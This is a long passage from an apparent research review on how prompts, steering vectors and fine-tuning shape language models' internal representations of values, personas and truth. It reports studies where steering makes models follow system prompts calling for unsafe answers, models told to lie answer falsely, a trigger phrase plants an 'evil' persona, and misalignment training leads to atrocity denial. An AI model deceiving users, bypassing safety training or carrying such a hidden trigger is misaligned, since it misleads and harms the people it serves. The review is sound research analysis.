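| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.52 | 0.146 | 0.369 | 0.379 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.285 | 0.470 | 0.230 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 0.41 | 0.292 | 0.440 | 0.214 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0.45 | 0.304 | 0.462 | 0.205 |
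| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | not tested | 0.209 | 0.446 | 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | not tested | 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.258 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | not tested | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.348 |

Han and colleagues describe the improvement in gender marking as significant but give no margins of error. At a steering strength of 4, accuracy rose by 1 point in Qwen and fell by 1 in Llama. At 8, it rose by 5 points in Qwen and 6 in Llama. If the requests are evenly split between women and men, a model that always used masculine forms would score 0.50, so neither steered model is clearly more accurate than one that ignores the instruction. Separate scores for each gender would show whether steering made the models follow the request or only changed which gender they use by default.

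On IFEval, the paper reports negligible gains for constraints such as strict JSON, and concludes that the component works only within a model's existing abilities. It gives a figure for format constraints as a whole, but none for JSON alone. More importantly, the overall results are worse than "negligible gains" suggests, since accuracy roughly halved in two of the three models and rose by 2 points in the third.

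Llama met 82% of the punctuation constraints without steering but only 38% at a strength of 8, so a lack of ability can't explain the losses. The steering may have been too strong, since a strength of 4 had already lowered some of Llama's scores in the experiments on values. The researchers could check this by repeating the test at lower strengths and comparing the component with random directions of the same length. Until then, the IFEval results count against a general compliance mechanism.

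Steering along the component had the largest effects when system prompts conflicted with safety training. It made chat models much more likely to follow system prompts that called for unsafe answers. This result is consistent with the compliance hypothesis and with several others.

### Other explanations for the common direction

The simplest explanation is that the component makes a model repeat words from its prompt. Han and colleagues partly accept this, connecting the component with induction heads, which copy earlier text, and with a habit of echoing instructions, which human feedback may have rewarded. Repeating "success" under Achievement and "safety" under Security would not make the differences similar, but the prompts also share some wording, such as "You value" and "Value Definition". The study lists ten common words from the steered answers for each value. "Values" appears in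 the lists for six of the ten stated vectors and eight of the ten stated remainders, but none of the learned vectors. So at least part of what the prompts add probably comes from this shared wording.

The component might also express values more strongly. But if each stated vector were just a longer version of the learned one, the differences would be exactly as similar to one another as the learned vectors are. Stronger expression would add a common direction only if it involved something general, such as an emphatic or motivational tone. A few of the neurons that Han and colleagues classify as unique to stated values are slight evidence for this. One for Tradition responds to encouraging, advisory language addressed to the reader, and others for Achievement and Self-Direction respond to text about personal growth.

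Weaker refusal would explain the results on safety training without any effect on compliance in general. It would also explain why IFEval scores did not improve, since models don't refuse instructions such as leaving out commas. It is less clear why refusal would affect vectors extracted from answers to everyday questions. Perhaps a model that fails to express a stated value sometimes says that, as an AI, it has no values, and this overlaps with how it refuses. Researchers could test the refusal explanation by removing a known refusal direction from the component and measuring how much of its effect remains.

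The subtraction could even produce a common direction that has nothing to do with prompts. Suppose that all the learned vectors share a part $g$, all the stated ones share a part $p$, and $l_i$ and $s_i$ are the parts specific to each value. Then

$$d_i = (s_i + p) - (l_i + g) = (s_i - l_i) + (p - g)$$

Even if $p$ were zero, all ten differences would share $-g$. The vocabulary of the learned vectors suggests that $g$ is not negligible. After Han and colleagues project out the stated vector, "specific" is among the 25 most strongly promoted tokens for six of the ten values, often alongside words such as "various", "typically" and "information". The corresponding parts of the stated vectors often suppress the same kind of word. The common component may therefore partly be a move away from the neutral, explanatory style of an ordinary answer. Calculating the mean pairwise cosine separately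 for the learned and stated vectors would help show how much each set contributes.

### Leaving the Assistant behind

A move away from ordinary answers could also be a move away from the character a chat model normally plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from lawyers to ghosts, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. They then took the average activation when the model answered as itself and subtracted the mean of the fully played roles. The resulting direction points towards the default Assistant.

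Steering the models slightly away from the Assistant made them more willing to take on a role completely, and stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Steering along this direction also affected how easily persona prompts could overcome safety training. All five of Han and colleagues' templates ask the model to answer as someone who holds the value, and one begins with "Let's roleplay". If the common prompted component mainly moves a model out of its Assistant role, we would expect the large effects on safety and the lack of improvement on punctuation.

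Some direct evidence supports this explanation. For both Power and Benevolence, the stated vector was closer than the learned one to the persona-based directions for altruism and forgiveness. For Power and forgiveness, the cosine was 0.09 for the stated vector and −0.21 for the learned one. Han and colleagues attribute this to the persona-style prompts used to derive those directions.

The relevant difference may be broader than one between characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from Assistant and role-play activations, and finds that strengthening features related to narrative text moves a model towards the role-play end. A model may therefore use some of the same mechanisms to play a character and to tell a story.

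Vectors for different traits can also be related without sharing a compliance mechanism. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Bhandari and colleagues found that steering directions for the "Big Five" personality traits depend on one another geometrically. A cosine of 0.476 between differences is harder to interpret without knowing how similar such vectors usually are. It would be most useful to compare the common prompted component with the Assistant direction in the same model.

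### Failed compliance in the comparison set

The way Han and colleagues sort the answers creates a more basic problem, which they do not discuss. An answer that doesn't express Stimulation fails to follow the prompt "You value Stimulation", but without a value prompt there is no such instruction for it to violate. The stated vector therefore reflects the difference between following and not following the prompt, as well as the difference between expressing and not expressing the value. The learned vector reflects only the difference in expression.

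Suppose that expressing value $i$ adds $w_i$ to the average activation, and that following the system prompt adds $k$. Then

$$v_{L,i} = w_i, \qquad v_{S,i} = w_i + k, \qquad d_i = k$$

All ten differences would be identical even if $k$ did nothing to make the model comply. It could just represent the fact that the answer matches the request, much as probes can detect whether a finished text satisfies a constraint. So the similarity of the differences is weak evidence of a mechanism that causes compliance, and the argument for one has to rely on the steering results.

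The failures may also often come from the same questions, whichever value the prompt names. A strong value prompt probably succeeds on most questions where the value could be relevant, which leaves questions where any value is hard to express. Ten stated vectors that all point away from these questions would share a direction that reflects the questions' topics. The learned vectors would share less of this direction, because without a prompt many ordinary answers also fail to express a given value.

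To separate value from compliance, researchers could use two opposite prompts with the same questions and sort the answers to both.

| Prompt | Answer expresses Stimulation | Answer expresses the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Value Stimulation | $A$: complies | $B$: does not comply |
| Value the opposite | $C$: does not comply | $D$: complies |

If each letter stands for the average activation in its cell, the value and compliance directions are

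$$v_{\text{value}} = \frac{(A + C) - (B + D)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{compliance}} = \frac{(A + D) - (B + C)}{2}$$

Each formula weights the two prompts equally, so any constant effect of their wording cancels. The value direction comes from comparing sets with equal shares of compliant answers, and the compliance direction comes from comparing sets that express Stimulation equally often. Han and colleagues' stated vector corresponds roughly to $A - B$, which adds the two directions.

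*Persona Matters* (2026) already uses part of this design to extract personality traits. It prompts a model for a trait and for its opposite, and keeps only coherent answers that a judge considers successful. This contrast corresponds to $A - D$, which holds compliance constant but does not remove any effect of the prompts' wording. Cells $B$ and $C$ are harder to fill because capable models seldom express the opposite of what they were told, and the questions would need to match across all four cells. If the compliance directions for ten values still agreed, and steering along their mean improved how models follow unrelated instructions, the evidence for a general mechanism would be much stronger.

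### The component in a base model

Han and colleagues also tested the component in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, in cases where the system prompt conflicted with safety. Without steering, the model complied with the unsafe prompts 89% of the time. Adding the component raised this to about 97%, and subtracting it at the highest strength lowered it to about 57%.

The starting rate leaves little room for an increase. It also suggests that the model rarely refused, as we would expect before safety training, so the component is unlikely to have worked mainly by weakening refusal. Subtracting the component has a larger effect, but the cause is unclear. The model may use the component to stay consistent with its prompt, or strong steering may have damaged the text so much that it no longer counted as an unsafe answer. Subtracting random directions of the same length would help distinguish these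 explanations.

If the effect is real, the component existed in some form before instruction tuning. Elsewhere in the paper, Han and colleagues link it to training with human feedback, which rewards following instructions closely. But using descriptions in the prompt also helps a base model predict text, because a text that introduces a thrill-seeker will probably go on to show one. Web text also contains many instructions followed by suitable answers.

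Lu and colleagues found something similar for personas. They ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on answers written by its tuned version, and the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model represents the differences between the roles, but it doesn't show that the model would adopt a role when told to.

Tuning could then contribute by making prompts activate the component more strongly or more reliably, and by teaching the model to treat the system message as a description of itself. Sun and colleagues' finding that tuning mostly changes when neurons activate, rather than what they write, would fit this account. Researchers could test this by giving the base and tuned versions the same value prompts and measuring how far each prompt moves the activations along the component. If the movement is much larger in the tuned model,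 tuning has strengthened the link between the prompt and the component.

### The missing removal test

Han and colleagues don't report removing the component while a model answered under an ordinary value prompt, so their results don't show whether the model needs it.

Subtraction in the base model is not a substitute, because subtracting a fixed amount can push activations well past the point where the component is absent. Activation capping, a method from Lu and colleagues, comes closer. It limits activations along the Assistant direction to their normal range, and it reduced harmful answers in conversations that had drawn models away from the Assistant, without making the models less capable. But it acts on a different direction, and the experiments measured harmful behaviour instead of stated values.

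Researchers could test this properly by projecting the component out at every token while a model answers, once under "You value Stimulation" and once without a value prompt. If the component carries out the instruction, Stimulation should fall to about its unprompted level with the prompt and barely change without it. A similar fall in both cases would mean that the component helps express the value itself. No change in either case would mean that the component can push a model towards compliance but isn't needed to follow a value prompt.

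## Being told to hold a view and being trained to hold it

A system prompt can make a model talk like someone who holds a value, but it is less clear whether the prompt changes what the model represents as true. Values are a poor test of this, because "You value Stimulation" is neither true nor false. Historical characters are a better test, since they held many factual beliefs that we now know are wrong.

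In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs and checked whether those beliefs began to look true in the models' activations. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin may state that light travels through a luminiferous aether while a truth probe on its activations still classifies that statement as false. The study mainly used Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and repeated the key tests on Qwen 3 8B. Here, a model's "belief" is shorthand for both the truth probe's result and how firmly the model stands by a claim.

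### Fifteen characters and a truth probe

Ten of the 15 characters were historical figures, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each had 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 others, also false and on similar topics, that the character would have rejected. If playing Darwin made all false statements look truer, both sets would change equally, so a difference between them suggests that Darwin's own views had an effect.

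The researchers compared five ways of changing a model:

| Method | What the model received |
|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge |
| In-context facts | Up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life, without the name |
| Persona fine-tuning | Training on 300 answers in character, plus the system prompt |
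| Character training | DPO towards answers that fit a short statement of the character's outlook, then training on self-descriptions, plus the system prompt |
| Misalignment training | Training on bad medical advice, with no character |

The last method produces emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated topics. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

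A prompt was enough to establish the character's identity. When asked for details such as a name and birthplace, the prompted Llama model answered as the character 100% of the time, compared with 98.4% after persona fine-tuning and 50.4% with 32 in-context facts. Fine-tuning made the model play the character more thoroughly on broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model rated these answers from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character), and prompting scored 59.0 while persona fine-tuning scored 86.8.

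The truth probe is a linear probe trained on 800 true and 800 false factual statements. It reads the residual stream at the last token of a statement $x$ and gives it a score $s(x)$, which the researchers rescaled:

$$z(x) = \frac{s(x) - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}, \qquad \text{lift} = \bar{z}_{\text{after}} - \bar{z}_{\text{before}}$$

An average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The lift is how far the scores of a set of false statements move towards 1. Training can rotate the direction along which a model separates true from false, so the researchers fitted a new probe to each model whose weights they had changed.

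They also tested the models' behaviour. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| | Persona fine-tuning | Character training | Misalignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift towards "true" | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
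| Claims defended under challenge | 14.2% | 62.3% | 56% |
| Later reasoning consistent with the claim | 34.5% | 70.1% | 82% |

The lift for character training is measured relative to the false statements that the character would have rejected. The other two are direct changes.

The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the probe's scale after persona fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. Statements that were true both in the character's time and today scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended 64.9% of those true statements, so it didn't give in to every objection, but it often withdrew false claims while still speaking as the character. This is good evidence that a model can speak fluently as Darwin without treating Darwin's mistakes as facts.

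Prompting had a small selective effect of its own. Under a system prompt, the probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for the character's false beliefs (by 0.91 in raw units) than for falsehoods the character would have rejected (by 1.88). On Qwen's rescaled measure, the equivalent difference was only 0.033, and it was positive for 9 of the 15 characters. In-context facts had a similar effect on Llama, but facts from other characters' lives produced about three-quarters of that effect, so part of the change reflects old-fashioned biography in general. These results fit Sturgeon and colleagues' description of role-play as shallow better than the claim that it leaves the model's representations unchanged.

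### What the misaligned model defends

The figures of +0.28 and 56% describe different claims. The researchers tested misalignment training on 13 categories of statement. The lift of +0.28 is the average for the two categories that moved most, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. Averaged over all 13, the lift is 0.11 on Llama. On Qwen it is 0.04, the same as the lift from persona fine-tuning.

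The 56% covers all 13 categories (218 of 390 claims), including factual errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended such errors at high rates, although Llama's truth-probe scores for these categories barely changed (+0.01). An appendix to the study therefore interprets the behavioural test as a measure of general rigidity. The misaligned Llama also defended false claims more often than true ones it had stated (56% against 35%), which would be strange if defending a claim meant believing it. Training on confidently bad advice may simply teach a model to stand by bad answers.

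The probe results for claims about atrocities are better evidence of an internal change. When the researchers scored the misaligned models with the original models' probes, the lifts were larger, at +0.48 for atrocity denial on Llama. They also trained models to play Ada Lovelace, using the same settings and number of examples as for the misaligned models. With about 7,000 examples on Llama, the lifts were +0.17 for the character and +0.44 for misalignment. With 4,000 examples on Qwen, they were +0.07 for the character and +0.03 for misalignment. The amount of training therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole contrast, but this check covers only one character, and the lifts vary a lot between runs.

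The choice of probe matters more for character training. The table shows how much further the characters' false beliefs moved on Qwen than the matched falsehoods did.

| Probe | Persona fine-tuning | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the trained model | +0.047 | +0.089 |
| Taken from the original model | +0.089 | +0.050 |

The order of the two methods reverses. On Llama, the figure for character training drops from +0.201 to +0.04 with the original probe, though it rises to +0.39 if the researchers keep the original direction and adjust only the scale. Character training clearly makes a model more committed in conversation, and on Llama it made the model deny modern truths far more often. It remains uncertain how much character training changes the representation of truth.

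### Why training can leave a belief unchanged

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the training answers become more probable. With a persona prompt $c$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$ in character, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(q,y)} \log P(y \mid c, q)$$

This formula doesn't refer to what the model represents as true. Training could lower the loss by changing how the model represents the aether, or by strengthening its existing ability to write like a Victorian naturalist. Because the prompt $c$ is present throughout training, the model can also make the new behaviour depend on that prompt.

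The content of the examples also matters. All the characters answered the same 300 questions. One asked for a smell that brings back memories, and Darwin's answer describes the forests of Brazil. A model can learn to produce such answers without changing how it represents physics. Training on other data can have deeper effects. In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on invented facts could treat them much like genuine knowledge, although the effect was brittle for facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

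Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while misalignment training partly changes the model's view of the world. They point out that the truth direction barely rotates under persona fine-tuning (its cosine with the original is 0.97) but rotates a lot under misalignment training (0.58). However, the first figure comes from layer 30 of Llama and the second from layer 56, where the cosine is 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore rotates the direction most at that layer but produces a smaller lift than misalignment training, so rotation is a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed.

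### Instructions to lie

Other studies seem to show that a prompt alone can reverse a model's representation of truth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to label "True" or "False". One system prompt told the model to be honest, another told it to be deceptive and assess every statement incorrectly, and a third was neutral. On simple statements, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one.

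The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each prompt and layer to predict the model's answer from the activation just before the answer. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the fact and that later layers select the opposite word.

That may be right, but the accuracy of these probes can't show it. When a model lies consistently, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, and a linear probe can reverse its prediction by changing the sign of its weights:

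$$1 - \sigma(w^{\top}x + b) = \sigma(-w^{\top}x - b)$$

A probe that predicts the lie therefore also predicts the truth. It will be equally accurate whether the activation contains the fact, the answer the model is about to give, or both.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found that the deceptive prompt changed Llama's average features sharply around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts produced similar features. These averages cover the whole dataset. If the deceptive prompt only swapped the representations of true and false statements, the average over equal numbers of each would stay the same. The shift must therefore include something else, such as a general representation of being told to deceive.

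A more informative test compares the directions themselves. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones, once under an honest prompt and once under a prompt to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perpendicular in the middle layers and almost opposite in the later ones. The same happened when a prompt told the model to agree with a user who was wrong. The pattern held across many wordings (156 for lying alone), after the researchers had excluded trials in which the model didn't follow the instruction. They propose that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to comply.

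The rotation could also appear if nothing rotated. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $y$ be 1 if the model is about to answer "True" and −1 if "False". Suppose that each layer contains a fixed direction $f$ for the fact and a fixed direction $o$ for the answer, both of length 1 and at right angles:

$$x = a\,\tau f + b\,y\,o$$

An honest model has $y = \tau$, and a lying one has $y = -\tau$. The two truth directions are then $2(af + bo)$ and $2(af - bo)$, and their cosine is

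$$\cos = \frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

In early layers, where the model has not yet prepared an answer, $b = 0$ and the cosine is 1. When the answer is as strong as the fact, the cosine is 0. When the answer is three times as strong, the cosine is −0.8, but the fact can still be read along $f$. When a model lies successfully, its late layers must favour the wrong word, so some reversal is inevitable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the answer words so that "blue" means true in half the trials and false in the rest.

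In a spatial task, the direction for left and right also reversed when the model had to answer from another person's position, a result that fits either explanation. Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. A handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the effect on the answer, and the rotation increased along with that effect, while random heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation produces the lie.

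These results conflict less with the study of historical characters than their titles suggest.

| Study | What the prompt asks for | How the researchers measured truth | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | A character with some false beliefs | Probe trained on plain statements | 30 and 56 of 80 in Llama, 24 of 36 in Qwen |
| Long and colleagues | A wrong answer every time | New probe for each prompt, trained to predict the answer | All, with the sharpest shift at 10 to 15 of 32 in Llama |
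| Yang and colleagues | A lie, or agreement with a mistaken user | Difference between true and false statements under each prompt | All, with the reversal in later layers |

Sturgeon and colleagues read the activation at the end of the statement, before the model has to answer. They report similar results when the statement is part of the model's own turn. Long and colleagues read the activation just before the answer, where the word the model is about to produce influences it more. A model can represent the aether as fictitious at the end of the statement and prepare the answer "True" a few tokens later.

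The tasks also require different knowledge. A model told to answer every question wrongly first needs the right answer, while a model playing Darwin needs to know which errors he would have made. *Representations in Motion* partly addresses this difference with role-play scenarios, such as a salesman with a reason to exaggerate a product's quality, and reports similar patterns without an explicit instruction to lie.

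### Directions from prompts, changes from training

The evidence so far suggests that prompting and fine-tuning can both change a model's behaviour while leaving its factual knowledge mostly unchanged. They may also work through the same internal directions. Much of the work on this question uses persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers compute them like value vectors, except that one set of answers comes from system prompts that encourage a trait and the other from system prompts that discourage it.

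*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), for example, pairs "Respond like a strategic planner" with "Do not plan or outline". Lu and colleagues applied the method to a list of 240 traits and kept those where enough prompt pairs clearly changed a judge's score. The vectors come entirely from prompting, but they also track the effects of training.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on health advice. One dataset contained answers by an "evil" assistant, and another contained advice that was merely wrong. They then measured how far training had moved the model's activations along the evil persona vector $v$:

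$$\text{shift} = \frac{(\bar{a}_{\text{tuned}} - \bar{a}_{\text{base}})^{\top} v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Larger shifts were associated with more evil answers, and training on the evil data produced larger shifts than training on the wrong advice. In another experiment, researchers trained the model on 500 evil answers to prompts with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. The activations moved along the evil vector and the answers became evil only when the trigger was present.

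Su and colleagues say that the shift predicts behaviour, but it is computed using the fine-tuned model's activations, so it can't be measured before training. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The measure also averages over the answer tokens, and a malicious sentence may push activations along the evil vector in any model that processes it. Part of the shift could therefore reflect the text instead of a lasting change in the model. This effect would cancel if the base and fine-tuned models both read the same answers.

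Steering provides more direct evidence of shared representations. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early checkpoints of a base model and added them to the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where they still changed the model's expression of those traits. The directions therefore existed before the model learned to follow instructions and remained usable after later training. Both a prompt and fine-tuning could use them.

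But fine-tuning also changes a lot that has nothing to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned for a different trait. For each version, the researchers subtracted the base model's average activations on 50 neutral prompts from the fine-tuned model's, which gave a direction. The component along a common axis was about 52% of each direction's length. If the directions were otherwise unrelated, any two of them would have a cosine of about $0.52^2 = 0.27$.

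Opposite traits did not produce opposite directions. With persona vectors, they do so by construction, because swapping the two sets of prompts turns $v$ into $-v$. The researchers had found six groups of traits in behaviour, but only one, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. However, they used neutral prompts, which may not bring out a specific trait very strongly.

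The common axis resembles the common prompted component that Han and colleagues found in value prompts, because both are shared across many traits or values. The angle between the two would be worth measuring in one model. A small angle would suggest that telling a model to hold a value and training it to hold that value have some general change in common, in addition to the value itself.

### How far a trained persona spreads

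A trained persona usually shows up outside the topic of its training data. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far this goes. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and counted how often each model answered in that way there and in other domains. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a probit transformation:

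$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become −1, 0 and 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as it becomes more common in the training domain.

For most pairs of domains, one line fitted all five models fairly well. To test this, the researchers predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four. The median $R^2$, the share of variation that the line explained, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. One exception was training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

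Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so less spread also meant less learning in the training domain. Restricting which layers could change altered the slope. From medicine to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.63 when only the first three layers changed and 0.37 when only the last three did. If $\alpha$ is −1 in both cases and 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, these slopes imply that 36% and 26% of the do-it-yourself answers would be unsafe, respectively. For sycophancy, the depth of the trained layers made little difference, and the rates in other domains were about as high as in the training domain.

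Depth plausibly matters because a change in the early layers alters the input of nearly everything that follows. Mukherjee and colleagues found no such pattern when they added a steering vector instead. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers and few at either end. The effect of training a layer therefore depends on more than the directions available there. Nobody seems to have tested whether prompts of different strengths fall on the same lines. If they did, a prompted persona and a trained one would spread in the same way, even if the model held to one more firmly than the other.

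### Combining a persona with a task

Most persona prompts also contain a task, as in "As a senior software engineer, review this design". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether the effects of the two parts simply add up in the residual stream. For each pair, the study compares an activation $h$ from four prompts: one with neutral wording for both parts ($h_{BB}$), one with the persona only ($h_{XB}$), one with the task only ($h_{BY}$) and one with both ($h_{XY}$). If the effects add up, then

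$$h_{XY} \approx h_{BB} + (h_{XB} - h_{BB}) + (h_{BY} - h_{BB})$$

To test this, Xu ran the full prompt, replaced the activation at its last token with the sum on the right, and measured how much the probabilities of the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 if they stay the same. In Gemma 2 2B, with four personas and three tasks, the median rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. The pattern was similar for the first two tokens of the answer, in two small Qwen2.5 models, and in a larger set of 48 combinations.

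This shows that the sum is a good enough substitute in the early and middle layers, but the persona's text is still in the prompt. The model can use that text again in later layers and at later tokens, so an error in one early activation may hardly matter. A second experiment suggests this is a serious problem. Xu looked for words typical of each persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer, in the 80 tokens after the prompt.

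| Condition | Answers with at least one typical word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 16 of 24 |
| Full prompt, with the sum at one token in layer 14 | 14 of 24 |
| Full prompt, with the persona's effect subtracted at that token | 15 of 24 |
| Task without the persona text | 1 of 24 |

Subtracting the persona's contribution did no more damage than replacing the activation with the sum. The model evidently doesn't depend on that one activation for the persona, so the test can't show that the sum preserves it.

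The study's more informative result is that inserting the sum did little to reproduce the persona text's effect. Xu replaced the persona text with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the sum at the last token of the prompt. The insertion lowered the median divergence from the answer to the full prompt only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the real activation from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, so errors in the addition can't be the main problem. Inserting the sum at several layers didn't substantially improve the result.

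This is probably because attention heads keep attending to the words of the persona throughout the answer, so one position cannot replace them all. Function vectors can replace an instruction for tasks with very short answers, where attending to earlier words matters less. The result also doesn't rule out sustaining a persona with a vector, because steering usually adds one at every token of the answer, which is a much larger intervention than a replacement at one position.

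### Fifty behaviours by prompt and by vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared prompting with this kind of steering on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it. For each behaviour, they built a vector from five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it or were neutral, and added the vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 graded how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The study gives these averages for four of its five categories:

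| Category | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

In the fifth category, style and format, steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a particular identity requires. The contrast between the categories supports this, but the scores make steering look better than it was, because an answer can score highly for neuroticism, for example, without addressing what the user asked. Across all behaviours, answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompting Llama and 82.4 for prompting GPT-4.1. Coherence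 fell to 49.3 from about 88. Results also varied widely within a category, which the averages don't show. Steering raised the score for hallucination by more than 60 points, so it must have done considerably worse than prompting on other misaligned behaviours.

Llama presumably stores a lot of information about Marie Curie, since a one-line prompt is enough to produce a convincing imitation. Attention heads can use her name in the prompt at every step to retrieve her work, dates and way of speaking. The steering vector is the same at every token, and it is averaged over answers to many questions, which probably blurs such details. Bas and Novak also used a single layer for all 50 behaviours, and acknowledge that some might respond better to steering at another layer.

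## What happens when an instruction meets a competing influence

When an instruction conflicts with another influence, the model's answer shows which one prevailed but not why. A model that doesn't follow "respond in JSON" may never have registered the instruction, or it may have registered it and given more weight to something else.

Models rarely mention conflicts between instructions in their replies. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of contradictory instructions. Of the replies that followed one of the two, at most 3% mentioned the contradiction or hedged. Researchers therefore have to look at activations to find out what happened to the instruction the model didn't follow.

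### System message against user message

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible output constraints, such as answering in JSON or in plain English. They put one constraint in the system message and its opposite in the user message, then swapped them. They repeated this with 50 tasks and five wordings of each message. When a prompt contained only one constraint, all eight models obeyed it at least 94% of the time. When the constraints conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in another model.

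To measure how much the system message itself mattered, the researchers also put both constraints in one user message and calculated

$$\Delta = P(\text{system constraint wins} \mid \text{separate messages}) - P(\text{first constraint wins} \mid \text{one message})$$

The eight models fell into three groups:

| Effect of the system message | Models and $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| More compliance | Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) |
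| Almost no change | Gemma-3-27B (+0.02), Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) |
| Less compliance | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26), Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) |

Gemma-3-27B has no separate system role, and its chat template simply adds the system text to the user's message, which probably explains its score.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives less weight to the system role. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models that Laddha and colleagues tested, the first of two contradictory lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A model that followed the first line 80% of the time within a message and 35% of the time across messages, whatever the roles, would score −0.45. The positive scores are more convincing, because the system constraint had to overcome this disadvantage.

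Laddha and colleagues also sent the same labelled policy at the start of the conversation, either as a system message or as a user message. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was a system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Putting an instruction in the system message evidently doesn't always make a model more likely to follow it.

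### Predicting the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system message least. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and trained linear probes on it to predict which side the answer would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two outcomes) of 97%.

Part of this could come from recognising the prompt, since some constraints usually win. To test this, the researchers trained another classifier only on which constraints conflicted, how each was worded and which one was in the system message. It reached 80%, so the activations seem to add 17 points.

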